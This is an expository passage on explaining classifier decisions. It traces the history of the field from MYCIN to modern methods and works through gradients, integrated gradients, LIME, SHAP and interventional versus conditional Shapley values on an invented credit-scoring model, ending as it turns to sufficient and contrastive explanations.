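# Explaining a Classifier's Decisions: Which Features Mattered, Why the Model Has Its Structure, and Whether the Decision Is Justified

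## Three questions about a classifier's decision

A classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into classes. A bank may use one to sort loan applications into "grant" and "refuse", and a hospital may use one to separate harmless skin marks from suspicious ones. The program receives each case as a list of features, which are single items of input such as a missed payment or the brightness of one pixel. It combines the features into a number, called the score, and compares the score with a threshold. The resulting class is the decision. Since the 1970s, researchers have worked on explaining the output of decision-making programs to the people who build them, rely on them or are affected by their decisions. They now call the field explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI.

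Early programs of this kind ran on rules that people had written. Machine learning, as Selbst and Barocas describe it in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), replaces these rules with relationships that an algorithm finds in a large set of examples. The formula that turns features into a score contains adjustable numbers called parameters, and training is the search for good values for them. Developers collect past cases whose outcome they know, such as borrowers who did or did not repay. In the most common procedure, the algorithm starts with arbitrary parameter values, computes a score for every past case and measures how far the scores are from the outcomes. If the model puts a borrower's chance of default at 0.8 and the borrower repaid, the squared error, a common measure, is 0.8² = 0.64. The algorithm then works out whether slightly increasing or decreasing each parameter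 would reduce the average error, moves each one a little in that direction, and repeats the process, often many thousands of times. A decision tree, which is a branching series of yes-or-no tests, is built one test at a time instead, but the algorithm still chooses the tests by how well they fit the examples.

Training gives each parameter a value that lowers the error, regardless of why a feature is associated with default or whether a lender ought to use it. People at the bank usually choose the threshold, weighing losses from default against turning away customers who would have repaid. Two lenders with the same model can therefore decide differently about the same person.

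### Who asks, and what for

Someone who asks why a classifier refused a loan may be asking one of three questions. The feature question is which inputs drove this output, and by how much. The structure question is what the model's internal parts compute and why training produced them. The justification question is what good reasons support making this decision about this person. This division draws on older distinctions and is a convenient way to organize a large field, but it is not a standard among researchers.

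Developers mostly ask the feature question to find faults. Sheh and Monteath, in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, give the example of a military system that mistakes a turtle for a weapon. A map of the pixels that mattered helps to locate the error. The people in charge would also want to ask a structure question, which is how training led the model to rely on those pixels. The answer may suggest where else the model will make the same mistake and how to repair it.

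An auditor working for a regulator or the bank's board asks about features to check whether the score depends on something the law forbids using. She may ask about the model's structure to judge whether good test results will carry over to applicants unlike those in the test. Her report must also take a position on whether the bank may keep making decisions this way, which the answers to those two questions don't settle.

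A clinician treating a patient can compare the features behind a risk score with what she knows of the patient, and disregard the score if it depends on an outdated laboratory value. She has less use for the model's internals. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, the philosopher Páez points out that nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer to understand the model as a computer scientist does, yet many researchers build explanations that suit themselves.

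The loan applicant may want to find an error in her file, to learn what to change before she applies again, or to decide whether she has grounds to contest the refusal. Features help with all of these, but contesting a decision also takes reasons why it was wrong, and that brings in the justification question. (Some laws entitle her to a statement of reasons, which need not answer all three questions.)

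What an explanation can leave out therefore depends on who is asking, but every explanation has to leave something out. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) argues that the full model together with its training data might be a complete explanation, but no human could understand it, and any version a human can understand is only approximately correct. It also notes that a decision on a single input nearly always has several possible explanations.

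People using the same program may ask both how it reached a result and what justifies that result. In the spring of 1979, medical students and fellows tried out the Digitalis Therapy Advisor, a program that recommended doses of the heart drug digitalis, and spoke their questions aloud. Swartout, who tried to answer them, reports in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* that one user asked how the program had calculated a target that was lower than expected. Another asked why it recommended a temporary reduction, and Swartout replied that surgery was coming up and can make a patient more sensitive to the drug. A third was unsure what the program meant by "stable" kidney function. The trials were informal and Swartout did not analyze them formally, so they provide little evidence of how common each kind of question is.

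### An invented credit model

A small invented model makes the differences easier to see. It has three features, each 0 or 1: A is a missed payment, B is high use of available credit, and C is a recent move. Imagine that training on past loans produced this formula for the risk score:

r = 3AB + C

The lender refuses the loan when r is 3 or more. Three features of this kind give eight possible applicants, who fall into four groups.

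| Missed payment and high credit use | Recent move | Score r | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not both | No | 0 | Grant |
| Not both | Yes | 1 | Grant |
| Both | No | 3 | Refuse |
| Both | Yes | 4 | Refuse |

The applicant in the invented case has A = B = C = 1. Her score is 3 × 1 × 1 + 1 = 4, and the lender rejects her application.

In her case, the feature question is how much the missed payment, the high credit use and the move each contributed to the 4 and to the refusal. The structure question is what the product AB does inside the model, and why training led to a product instead of a separate weight for each feature. The justification question is whether the lender has good reasons to refuse her a loan on these grounds.

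The answer depends on whether she is asking about the score or the decision. Her move raised the score from 3 to 4, but the lender would have refused her at 3 as well. The product term makes the question harder to answer, because a missed payment adds 3 points only for someone with high credit use. Attribution methods, which assign each feature a number for its contribution, have to divide those 3 points between two features when neither has an effect without the other.

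### What MYCIN could not explain

People wanted to separate such questions before machine learning existed. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford built MYCIN, an expert system that advised physicians on infections and the drugs to treat them. Its medical knowledge consisted largely of if-then rules obtained from specialists, and many of the rules included a number for the strength of the conclusion.

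MYCIN gave explanations by displaying those rules. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues print a sample consultation in which the program asks whether the patient caught an infection in hospital. The physician types WHY instead of answering. The program displays its current goal, which is to find the category of the organism, and the rule that connects the question to that goal. Under this rule, if a gram-negative, rod-shaped organism can live with or without oxygen, and the patient did not catch it in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that it belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family of gut bacteria. Typing WHY again displays the next goal up, which is to identify the organism. Typing HOW goes in the other direction and displays the grounds for a fact. For the gram stain, the program replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the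 physician had answered.

To produce these replies, the program kept a tree of its goals and recorded which rules it had tried for each goal and whether they had succeeded. Because it printed the rules it had run, the explanation was unlikely to misdescribe the program. Few explanations of modern neural networks are as reliably accurate.

William Clancey, a member of the MYCIN team, ran into the limits of the program's explanations when he tried to turn its rules into teaching material for medical students. One rule forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under eight. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, an edited version of a 1983 article, explains that the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth. MYCIN could display the rule but not this reason, which was missing from the rule base because the program could give correct advice without it.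 MYCIN also could not explain the order of its questions. That order depended partly on the clauses within each rule, which often followed a plan the rule's author had never written down, and partly on the sequence in which people had entered competing rules.

Clancey sorted the missing knowledge under three heads. Strategy is the plan for ordering goals and hypotheses. Structure is the set of classifications that organise the subject, such as the kinds of meningitis. Support is the justification of an individual rule. His main example is a rule that takes steroid treatment, in a patient with bacterial meningitis, as evidence for E. coli and a few similar bacteria. The support is causal: steroids weaken the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection. Structure places steroids among the conditions that lower a patient's defences. The strategy is to look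 early for anything that widens the range of possible diagnoses. (Clancey's "structure" is the organisation of medical knowledge. The structure question is about the internal parts of a trained model.)

Swartout found the same gap in the digitalis program. Its explanation routine could translate the code into English, for instance stating that the program set a reduction factor to 0.75 when serum calcium was above 10. It could not give the reason, which is that high calcium, like digitalis, makes the heart more prone to dangerous rhythms. Swartout compares this to baking a cake successfully without knowing why the recipe calls for baking powder. To fix this, he built XPLAIN, a system that wrote the dosing program automatically from medical facts and general principles, and stored every step from the goal "administer digitalis" down to the arithmetic. One principle was to give less of a drug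 to a patient with a condition that worsens its harmful effects. When a physician asked about a step in the program, XPLAIN could look up the principle that had led to it.

In *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* (1990), Tong listed three things that expert-system researchers had learned to explain: the inference on a particular case, the knowledge base, and the control strategy, which is the order in which a program does its work. Almost all commercial tools offered a trace of the inference. Explaining the knowledge base or the control strategy properly required knowledge that the program did not need for its ordinary task, which is presumably why few vendors supplied it.

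Clancey revised his account in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993). He still thinks strategy, structure and support are a sound framework, but he no longer takes support to be an objective record of why a rule is correct. He calls it a design rationale, which should cite the shortcomings of the previous version in use, and adds that people can find any number of rationalisations for or against a rule as circumstances change. If he is right, a good causal explanation for a rule does not prove that the rule is correct, let alone that someone ought to act on it.

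The problem is harder for trained classifiers. XPLAIN could retrieve reasons because people had supplied them before the program existed. Developers don't write a trained model's parameters one at a time, so a given parameter may have no author's reason to retrieve, only the data, the error measure and the developers' related choices.

### Divisions drawn for trained models

Selbst and Barocas distinguish two complaints about such models. A model is inscrutable when its rules are so numerous, complex and interdependent that a person cannot follow them, and so needs a usable description of them. It is nonintuitive when a person can see the relationship it relies on but cannot find a sensible reason for it, and so needs an explanation of why the rules are what they are.

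Their minimum test of understanding is whether someone can simulate the model, meaning she can work out in her head what it will do with a given input. Anyone can simulate the invented credit model, but its formula doesn't explain why a recent move should be associated with default.

Selbst and Barocas argue that people usually judge whether a decision is justified by looking at the features and using intuition to decide if the grounds seem reasonable. This works when the grounds are plainly good or plainly bad, but not when the patterns are merely strange, and much of machine learning's value comes from such patterns. They think restricting models to causal relationships would not solve this problem, because the causes of human behaviour can be as complicated and surprising as any correlation. They propose looking at how the developers built the model, including the options the developers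 rejected.

"Why the rules are what they are" can still mean either how the model came to have them or whether they are justified. Suppose the training data for the invented model showed more defaults among people who had recently moved. That would explain how C got into the formula, but no amount of detail about training would settle whether the lender should count a recent move against an applicant.

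Miller (2018), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes justifying a decision from explaining how it was made, using a definition from Biran and Cotton (2017), in *Explanation and justification in machine learning*. A justification explains why a decision is good, and it need not describe how the decision came about. For example, the invented lender might defend its refusal by pointing to an unpaid court judgment that the model never received as input. The judgment could be a good reason to refuse, but it would be false as an account of the score. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which works through a credit-scoring example, finds the same difference in courts between the factors that affect a legal decision-maker and the reasons presented afterwards.

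Miller also shows how quickly and naturally a conversation can move from one kind of question to another. He imagines a user asking why a classifier of arthropods, the group that includes insects and spiders, labelled an image "spider" and not "beetle". The answer is that the animal has eight legs. The user then asks how the system learned that spiders have eight legs, and the answer is that almost all the eight-legged animals in its training set were labelled "spider". When the user asks why the animal couldn't be an octopus, which can also have eight legs, the answer is that the system's function is only to classify arthropods. The explanations have moved from a feature to the training data to the purpose of the system.

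Other authors classify explanations differently, and their categories do not match these three questions one for one. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) distinguishes four kinds of explanation: which inputs and procedures influenced the outcome, why the standards are just, how to correct the outcome or have someone review it, and who approved and supervises the judgment. The last does not clearly fit under the feature, structure or justification question. Sheh and Monteath, who want to help developers specify what a system must be able to explain, classify explanations by whether they come from the actual decision process or an observer's reconstruction, whether they stop at the features or go back to training, and whether they concern particular decisions or teach something more general. They call an explanation of a particular decision a "justification", so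 a list of influential features would count as a justification in their usage but not in Miller's.

Páez doubts that anyone can understand a decision without some understanding of the model behind it. Philosophers distinguish understanding why something happened from "objectual" understanding, a grasp of how the parts of a system depend on one another. Páez argues that the first is only a local form of the second. He considers a third kind, functional understanding, more limited. Someone gains it by changing the inputs and watching the outputs, so they generalise from a few trials without knowing the mechanism. If Páez is right, no one can fully answer the feature question without first making progress on the structure question.

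The strength of this point depends on the size of the model. A tester can run all eight inputs of the invented credit model and know everything about its scores without looking inside. With thirty yes-or-no features there are more than a billion combinations, and a tester who samples a few thousand needs some reason to think that the model treats the rest the same way. Knowing the mechanism can provide one. But even the complete table of eight scores does not determine the mechanism. A model that took the smaller of A and B, multiplied it by three and added C would give each applicant the same score as the credit model does, using a different calculation.

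## Measuring how much each feature contributed

An attribution is a list of numbers, one per feature, that measures how much each feature contributed to a classifier's output. To compute one, an analyst first chooses the output, usually the score or the decision. She then chooses a baseline, which is the reference input or population to compare the case with, and a method for dividing the difference in output among the features. She should report these choices with the numbers, because the same model and applicant can yield quite different lists under different choices. The invented credit model, r = 3AB + C, is small enough that we can show this by hand.

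### Choosing the output and the baseline

The applicant's recent move helps explain her score but not the refusal, because she would have been refused without it. If she wants to contest the refusal, an attribution of the score will point her to a feature that made no difference to the decision.

Developers more often explain the score than the decision, because small effects can change the score without changing the decision, and some methods only work on an output that changes gradually. "The score" can be ambiguous, because many classifiers compute a raw number and then convert it to a probability, and the two have different attributions.

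Contributions are differences, so the analyst also has to say what she is comparing the case with. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, point out that when people blame a cause, they implicitly compare what happened with a case where the cause was absent. In a credit file, absence can mean several things. An all-zero baseline is an applicant with no missed payment, low credit use and no recent move, whose score is 0. A population baseline is the whole pool of past applicants. Suppose 20% of the invented lender's past applicants had missed a payment, 50% had high credit use and 50% had recently moved, with these features independent of each other. Their mean score is 3 × 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 0.8. The analyst then has 4 points to divide among the features if she uses the all-zero baseline and 3.2 if she uses the population baseline.

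The baseline also affects which features can receive credit. For an applicant who has not moved, C gets 0 against the all-zero baseline, because C is 0 for both her and the baseline. Against the population, C gets −0.5, because half of the past applicants had moved, so she is better off than average in this respect.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

A gradient is a list of slopes, each measuring how fast the score changes when one feature increases slightly and the others stay fixed. *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) proposed using the gradient of the class probability as the explanation of a single classification. For the credit model, the slopes are 3B, 3A and 1, so at the applicant's input they are 3, 3 and 1.

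These add up to 7, although her score is only 4. Each slope measures how fast the score changes as one feature changes and everything else is held fixed. The 3 points from the product AB depend on both features, so they are counted in both slopes. The gradient is therefore a poor way to divide up a total, although it is a good guide to the effect of small changes.

The slope can also miss a feature altogether. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a score that equals x until x reaches 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the slope is zero, although x is the only reason the score isn't 0.

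The problem is worse for a decision, because a decision changes only at the threshold and its gradient is zero everywhere else. Baehrens and colleagues therefore trained a smooth model to predict the classifier's labels and used that model's gradient instead. They tried this on a classifier that separated one species of iris from two others. The smooth model reproduced the classifier's labels with an error of 3%. Its gradients indicated that one of the other two species differed from the first in having smaller petals, and the other in having larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole data set would not have shown that flowers were in the same class for opposite reasons.

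Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with flat regions. The analyst draws a straight line from the baseline to the input, measures the slopes at many points along it and averages them. She then multiplies each feature's average slope by the distance between its baseline value and its actual value:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here f is the model, x the input and x′ the baseline, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For the invented applicant and the all-zero baseline, all three features equal α along the line. The slope for A is 3α, which averages 1.5, so A contributes 1.5. B also contributes 1.5 and C contributes 1, for a total of 4.

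Integrated gradients add up to the difference between the score at the input and the score at the baseline. This property, called completeness, can be used to check the computed values, which are approximate because a computer can only average over a limited number of points. With four points (α = 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1), the total for the applicant is 4.75, which is clearly off; with a hundred, it is 4.03. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the approximation within 5%, although they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system.

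The researchers also used the method to find faults in networks. In one that sorted questions by the type of answer needed, they found that the name "charles" raised the score for "yes or no". In a chemistry network, atoms with different neighbours received identical attributions, which led them to a flaw in how the network combined its inputs.

Yes-or-no features are an awkward fit, because the line passes through values that no real case has. Nobody has half a missed payment. The formula 3A²B + C gives all eight possible applicants the same scores as the credit model, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1, but its integrated gradients are 2, 1 and 1. For the version that uses the smaller of A and B in place of their product, they don't exist at all. That formula has a kink wherever A equals B, which is everywhere on the line, so the slopes for A and B are undefined. (The same thing happens in an example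 that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, work through for the larger of two inputs.)

### Occlusion and LIME

Occlusion measures a feature's contribution without using slopes. The analyst replaces one feature with its baseline value, runs the model again and records how far the score falls. For an image, she covers one patch at a time and records the fall at each position. The invented applicant's score falls by 3 without the missed payment, by 3 without the high credit use and by 1 without the move. If she measures the decision instead of the score, counting a refusal as 1 and a grant as 0, the falls are 1, 1 and 0, because removing either of the first two features changes the decision to a grant.

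Each of these numbers measures how much the score changes when one feature is removed. They don't add up to the score, and they can mislead when two features have the same effect and either one is enough to produce it. If the lender added 3 points for a missed payment, high credit use, or both, and an applicant had both, removing either one would leave the 3 points in place, so occlusion would give both features 0.

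LIME removes many features at once, in many combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by describing the input as a set of parts that can be present or absent, such as the words of a text or patches of similar pixels in an image. The program makes several thousand altered copies of the input by switching off random parts, and runs the model on every copy. It gives each copy a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, according to the formula exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. Finally it fits a simple linear formula g to the model's outputs by making the weighted squared error as small as possible:

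Σ weight(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

The sum runs over the altered copies z. The user limits how many parts g may include, and the coefficients of g are the attributions.

On the credit model, the program can use all eight combinations of features. Suppose each feature switched off divides a copy's weight by four. The best-fitting formula is then −1.92 + 2.4A + 2.4B + C, which gives the applicant a score of 3.88 instead of 4. If all copies have equal weight, the formula is −0.75 + 1.5A + 1.5B + C, and her score is 3.25. As the weighting concentrates on the nearest copies, the coefficients for A and B approach the slope of 3. The width σ therefore affects the attribution. Lundberg and Lee (2017) note in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that LIME's settings of this kind are rules of thumb.

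Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of new messages. Using LIME, they found that one of its predictions depended on words such as "Posting", which occurs in message headers. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. The classifier would probably have done badly on text from other sources.

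Ribeiro and colleagues also describe cases in which LIME cannot work. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", switching patches on and off will never reveal the tone's effect, because the tone isn't in any one patch. And if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the input, no linear formula will fit it well. The user can at least measure how well the formula fits the altered copies, and the researchers suggest showing that measurement with the explanation.

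### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the game theorist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Applied to a classifier, the members are the features, and the proceeds are the difference between the score and the baseline. The analyst needs a number v(S) for every subset S of the features. This is the score, or the average score, when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from the baseline. With n features, the Shapley value of feature i is

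φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S and i) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all subsets S that leave out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The second bracket is what i adds when it joins S. The first is the probability that exactly the features in S come before i if the features arrive in random order. A Shapley value is therefore the average of what a feature adds over all orders of arrival.

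From the all-zero baseline, the missed payment adds nothing if it comes before the high credit use and 3 if it comes after. Each case occurs in half of the orders, so the missed payment's value is 1.5. The high credit use also has a value of 1.5, by the same reasoning. The move always adds 1, so its value is 1.

When the analyst fixes no features, the average score across the population is 0.8. Fixing the missed payment first raises it to 2.0, a gain of 1.2, because half of the population has high credit use to go with it. If she has already fixed the high credit use, fixing the missed payment raises the score from 1.1 to 3.5, a gain of 2.4, so the average gain is 1.8. Fixing the high credit use adds 0.3 or 1.5, depending on the order, for an average of 0.9. Fixing the move always adds 0.5. The three averages sum to 3.2, which is the score of 4 minus the mean of 0.8.

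| Method | Output | Baseline | Missed payment | High credit use | Recent move | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Score | None | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Occlusion | Score | All zero | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Integrated gradients | Score | All zero | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Shapley | Score | All zero | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Shapley | Score | Population | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| Shapley | Decision | All zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
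| Shapley | Decision | Population | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.9 |

The missed payment and the high credit use have identical roles in the formula, but measured against the population, the missed payment contributes twice as much. Missed payments are rarer than high credit use, so having one sets the applicant further apart from other people. The move's contribution drops from 1 to 0.5 because the population's average already includes half of its effect. Its contribution to the decision is 0 against either baseline, because a move never turns a grant into a refusal in this model.

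None of these lists shows that the first two features only work together. The formula 1.5A + 1.5B + C would also give the applicant a score of 4 and Shapley values of 1.5, 1.5 and 1 from the all-zero baseline. She might conclude from the 1.5 for her missed payment that her score would be 2.5 without it, but under the actual formula it would be 1. Some extensions of the Shapley value report joint effects separately and can assign the 3 points in the credit model to the pair.

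The exact calculation needs v for every subset, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so models with many features usually need an approximation. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, is Lundberg and Lee's name for Shapley values used in this way, and for a family of methods that approximate them. Their Kernel SHAP is a version of LIME. It fits the same kind of linear formula to altered copies of the input, but replaces LIME's weights with

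(n − 1) / [(n choose |S|) × |S| × (n − |S|)]

and forces the formula to be exact at the input and at the baseline. They proved that with these weights, and with every subset included, the coefficients equal the Shapley values. The largest weights go to subsets with very few features or nearly all of them. With fifteen features, a subset of one weighs 1,716 times as much as a subset of seven. In practice the program samples some of the subsets, so the result varies somewhat from run to run. For models that consist of decision trees, a later algorithm called TreeSHAP avoids sampling and computes the values exactly in a manageable time.

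### What the axioms settle

Supporters of Shapley values often defend them by listing axioms, which are properties that any fair division ought to have. Four of them together leave only one possible method:

- Efficiency: the attributions add up to the whole difference from the baseline.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every subset get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that never adds anything gets 0.
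- Linearity: the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their separate attributions.

The credit model shows how these properties determine the attributions. By linearity, the analyst can treat 3AB and C separately. In 3AB, the move never adds anything, so it gets 0. The other two features are interchangeable, and by efficiency their shares must add up to 3, so each gets 1.5. In C, the move gets the full 1 point. The general proof works the same way, because any model with a finite number of features can be split into pieces of this kind. Lundberg and Lee reach the same result from a slightly different list of properties, including consistency, which requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before in every combination, the feature's attribution must not fall.

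But the axioms apply to v, the table of values for subsets, and the analyst has to choose separately how to fill in that table. For the credit model, the all-zero baseline and the population give different tables, so the unique fair division is 1.5, 1.5, 1 with the first and 1.8, 0.9, 0.5 with the second. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compare several ways researchers had filled in the table and conclude that the results differ so much as to leave the uniqueness result "meaningless". That seems right as a criticism of anyone who cites the axioms to defend a particular set of numbers, though the axioms still rule out many ways of dividing the total once the analyst has fixed a baseline.

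Even with a fixed baseline, different reasonable axioms can lead to different attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input of 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole line from the baseline to the inputs, while Shapley values split the credit equally. The researchers call the choice between these results somewhat subjective. They had claimed that integrated gradients were the only method of their kind that satisfies another set of axioms, but later work found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn repaired the claim using several different sets of axioms.

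### Correlated features

So far the three features have been independent. In real credit files they seldom are, so the analyst has to decide how to fill in the features treated as unknown. Interventional Shapley values, also called marginal Shapley values, use values from the whole population, regardless of the known features. Conditional Shapley values use values from people who share the applicant's known features. If missed payments and high credit use tend to occur together, learning of a missed payment makes high credit use more likely, and conditional values take this into account.

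At another invented lender, applicants have high credit use exactly when they have missed a payment. Both are true of 20% of applicants, and half of all applicants have recently moved, independently of the other two features. For each real applicant, the formulas 3AB + C and 3A + C give the same score. The Shapley values against the population for an applicant with all three features are as follows.

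| Formula | Version | Missed payment | High credit use | Recent move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3AB + C | Interventional | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 3A + C | Interventional | 2.4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 3AB + C | Conditional | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| 3A + C | Conditional | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.5 |

The interventional values correctly show that 3A + C ignores credit use. Computing them requires running the formulas on people with a missed payment and low credit use, or the reverse, and this lender has no such customers. A model trained on this lender's data would have no examples of them to learn from, so its scores for them could be almost anything. *shapr* (2025), which describes a software package for conditional values, warns that interventional values can mislead for this reason when features are highly dependent. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) adds that they can inflate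 the apparent importance of correlated features.

The conditional values avoid impossible applicants, but they credit high credit use with 1.2 points in a formula that doesn't contain it. Sundararajan and Najmi saw this happen with real data. They trained a linear model on the records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten available features. Conditional Shapley values gave credit to the other seven as well. An auditor who found such a number next to a forbidden feature could wrongly conclude that the model was using it. (She might still want to know that the score tracks the forbidden feature through others, and conditional values can give a hint of that.)

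Conditional values are also harder to compute, because they require estimating how the unknown features are distributed for each subset of known ones. Looking up similar people in the data soon fails. If no past applicant has exactly the same income, age or account balance as the present one, fixing any single feature leaves only her own record, and every feature gets an equal share no matter what the model does. Sundararajan and Najmi found that counting near matches as matches helps, but they had no principled way to decide how near a match should be. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) compares other estimation methods, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models designed for data in tables. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that, as of September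 2026, two leading packages still gave no confidence intervals with established guarantees for the conditional importances they compute.

Researchers disagree about which version to prefer. *InstaSHAP* (2025) uses conditional values, arguing that the alternatives give too much weight to the model's algebra and too little to the statistics of the data. That algebra is what separates 3AB + C from 3A + C. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the application, and a different version did better in each of their two test cases, credit risk and biological discovery. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) makes the same distinction between interventional values, which credit only the features the model uses, and conditional values, which share the credit with correlated features. An applicant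 mostly wants to know what the lender's formula did with her file, which favours interventional values. Someone using a model to learn about a disease may care little about which of two correlated measurements the model used.

The terms are easy to confuse. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then suggested assuming that features are independent to make the computation easier, which turns the result into interventional values. *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" differently, to mean filling in the unknown features according to a causal model of how the known ones affect them.

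### Heat maps for images

An image classifier may take tens of thousands of pixels as input. A list of attributions that long would be unreadable, so analysts colour the picture by attribution. Two methods developed for neural networks use the network's internals to calculate these attributions with little computation.

Grad-CAM works on networks whose layers produce feature maps, coarse grids that record where a learned pattern occurs in the picture. It takes the last set of these maps and computes how strongly the class score responds to each one, averaged over all positions. It multiplies each map by that number, adds the maps together, sets negative values to zero and stretches the result to the size of the picture. The resulting heat map shows roughly which region mattered, but its values don't add up to the class score.

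Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the score and passes it backwards through the network. Each unit divides the amount it receives among the units that feed it, in proportion to what they contributed. If a unit holds 4 points and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 3 and 1. The total stays the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels. When contributions nearly cancel out, the shares can become very large, so a common version adds a small constant to the denominator used to calculate them. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the result can depend on how the network is built. They constructed two networks that give the same output for every input and found that relevance propagation explains them differently.

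### Advice for tables, images and text

The most detailed recent guidance is *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey that sorts these methods by the choices behind them. Its literature search covered work through 2024 and one paper from 2025, so it mostly consolidates older findings.

For tabular data, the survey recommends using interventional TreeSHAP by default and discussing conditional values when features are meaningfully connected, as when one column is computed from another. Newer work on conditional values favors them instead, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* says they have become standard. However, *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* reports that recent releases of TreeSHAP use interventional values unless the user changes the setting. Readers therefore cannot safely assume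 that a SHAP chart shows either kind unless it includes further details.

For images, the survey suggests Grad-CAM or a refinement called HiResCAM to find the important region, and integrated gradients for individual pixels. Pixel maps tend to be speckled, so it advises averaging over slightly noisy copies of the image or adding up the attributions within regions. The survey calls a zero baseline, such as a black image, almost always wrong for images and prefers a blurred copy or an average image. Sundararajan and colleagues had recommended a black image because it contains no objects. But integrated gradients multiply by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so black pixels get zero attribution, even when a black centre is what makes a skin mark look suspicious. An average image is often a uniform grey, however, and then grey pixels get zero attribution instead.

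LIME works on text by deleting words. Integrated gradients instead uses embeddings, the lists of numbers with which text classifiers represent each word or word fragment. Sundararajan and colleagues use an embedding of all zeros as the baseline. It corresponds to no actual word, but they found that it works, which they explain by saying that training tends to give unimportant words small numbers. Many language models also compute attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others. The survey advises against relying on these weights as attributions, because quite different weights can produce nearly the same prediction. Scoring each word separately also has the same weakness as scoring each feature in the credit model. The words in "not bad" have a joint effect, and any division of it between them is partly a convention.

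Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models mostly unsolved. These models produce long sequences instead of a single score, so the analyst must choose which part of the output to explain and whether to treat words, sentences or whole documents as features. Computing hundreds of gradients for a very large model also takes a lot of computation.

### Reporting the choices

The survey ends by proposing a checklist of ten things to report, though this is not an agreed standard. Three define the question: the model and the exact output, what counts as a feature, and the baseline. Four describe the method: how it fills in missing features, which path or subsets it uses, which axioms it satisfies, and how large the approximation error is. The last three are evidence that the explanation depends on the trained model, a measure of its faithfulness or stability, and the known weaknesses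 that apply.

One of the survey's sample reports is for a credit-risk model with 14 features. It lists the output (probability of default), the baseline (1,000 records from the training data), and the method (interventional TreeSHAP). It also includes a warning that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71, so the SHAP values may misstate their joint effect.

The report for the invented applicant could be short. It would state that the Shapley values explain her score of 4, not the refusal, and that the comparison is with past applicants, whose mean score is 0.8. The exact values are 1.8 for the missed payment, 0.9 for the high credit use and 0.5 for the move. The interventional and conditional versions are the same because the features are independent. The report should also state that the missed payment and the high credit use raise her score only in combination, since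 she could not work that out from the three values.

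## Finding the features that suffice and the smallest change that reverses a decision

Shapley values divide the applicant's score among her features, but they don't show which facts in her file were enough to get her refused, or which would have had to be different for her to be approved. For a simple enough classifier, an analyst can use logic to answer both questions exactly, without choosing a baseline.

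An abductive explanation, or sufficient set, is a smallest set of features whose values guarantee the decision whatever the other features are. If v is the applicant's input and f(v) the decision, a set S suffices when

for every input x: if x agrees with v on S, then f(x) = f(v)

A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features that could change so as to reverse the decision while the rest stay as they are. A set T qualifies when

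for some input x: x agrees with v outside T, and f(x) ≠ f(v)

A set of features is "smallest" if it stops working when it loses any of them, even if a shorter set exists. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which one feature suffices alone and two others suffice together, and both sets count as smallest.

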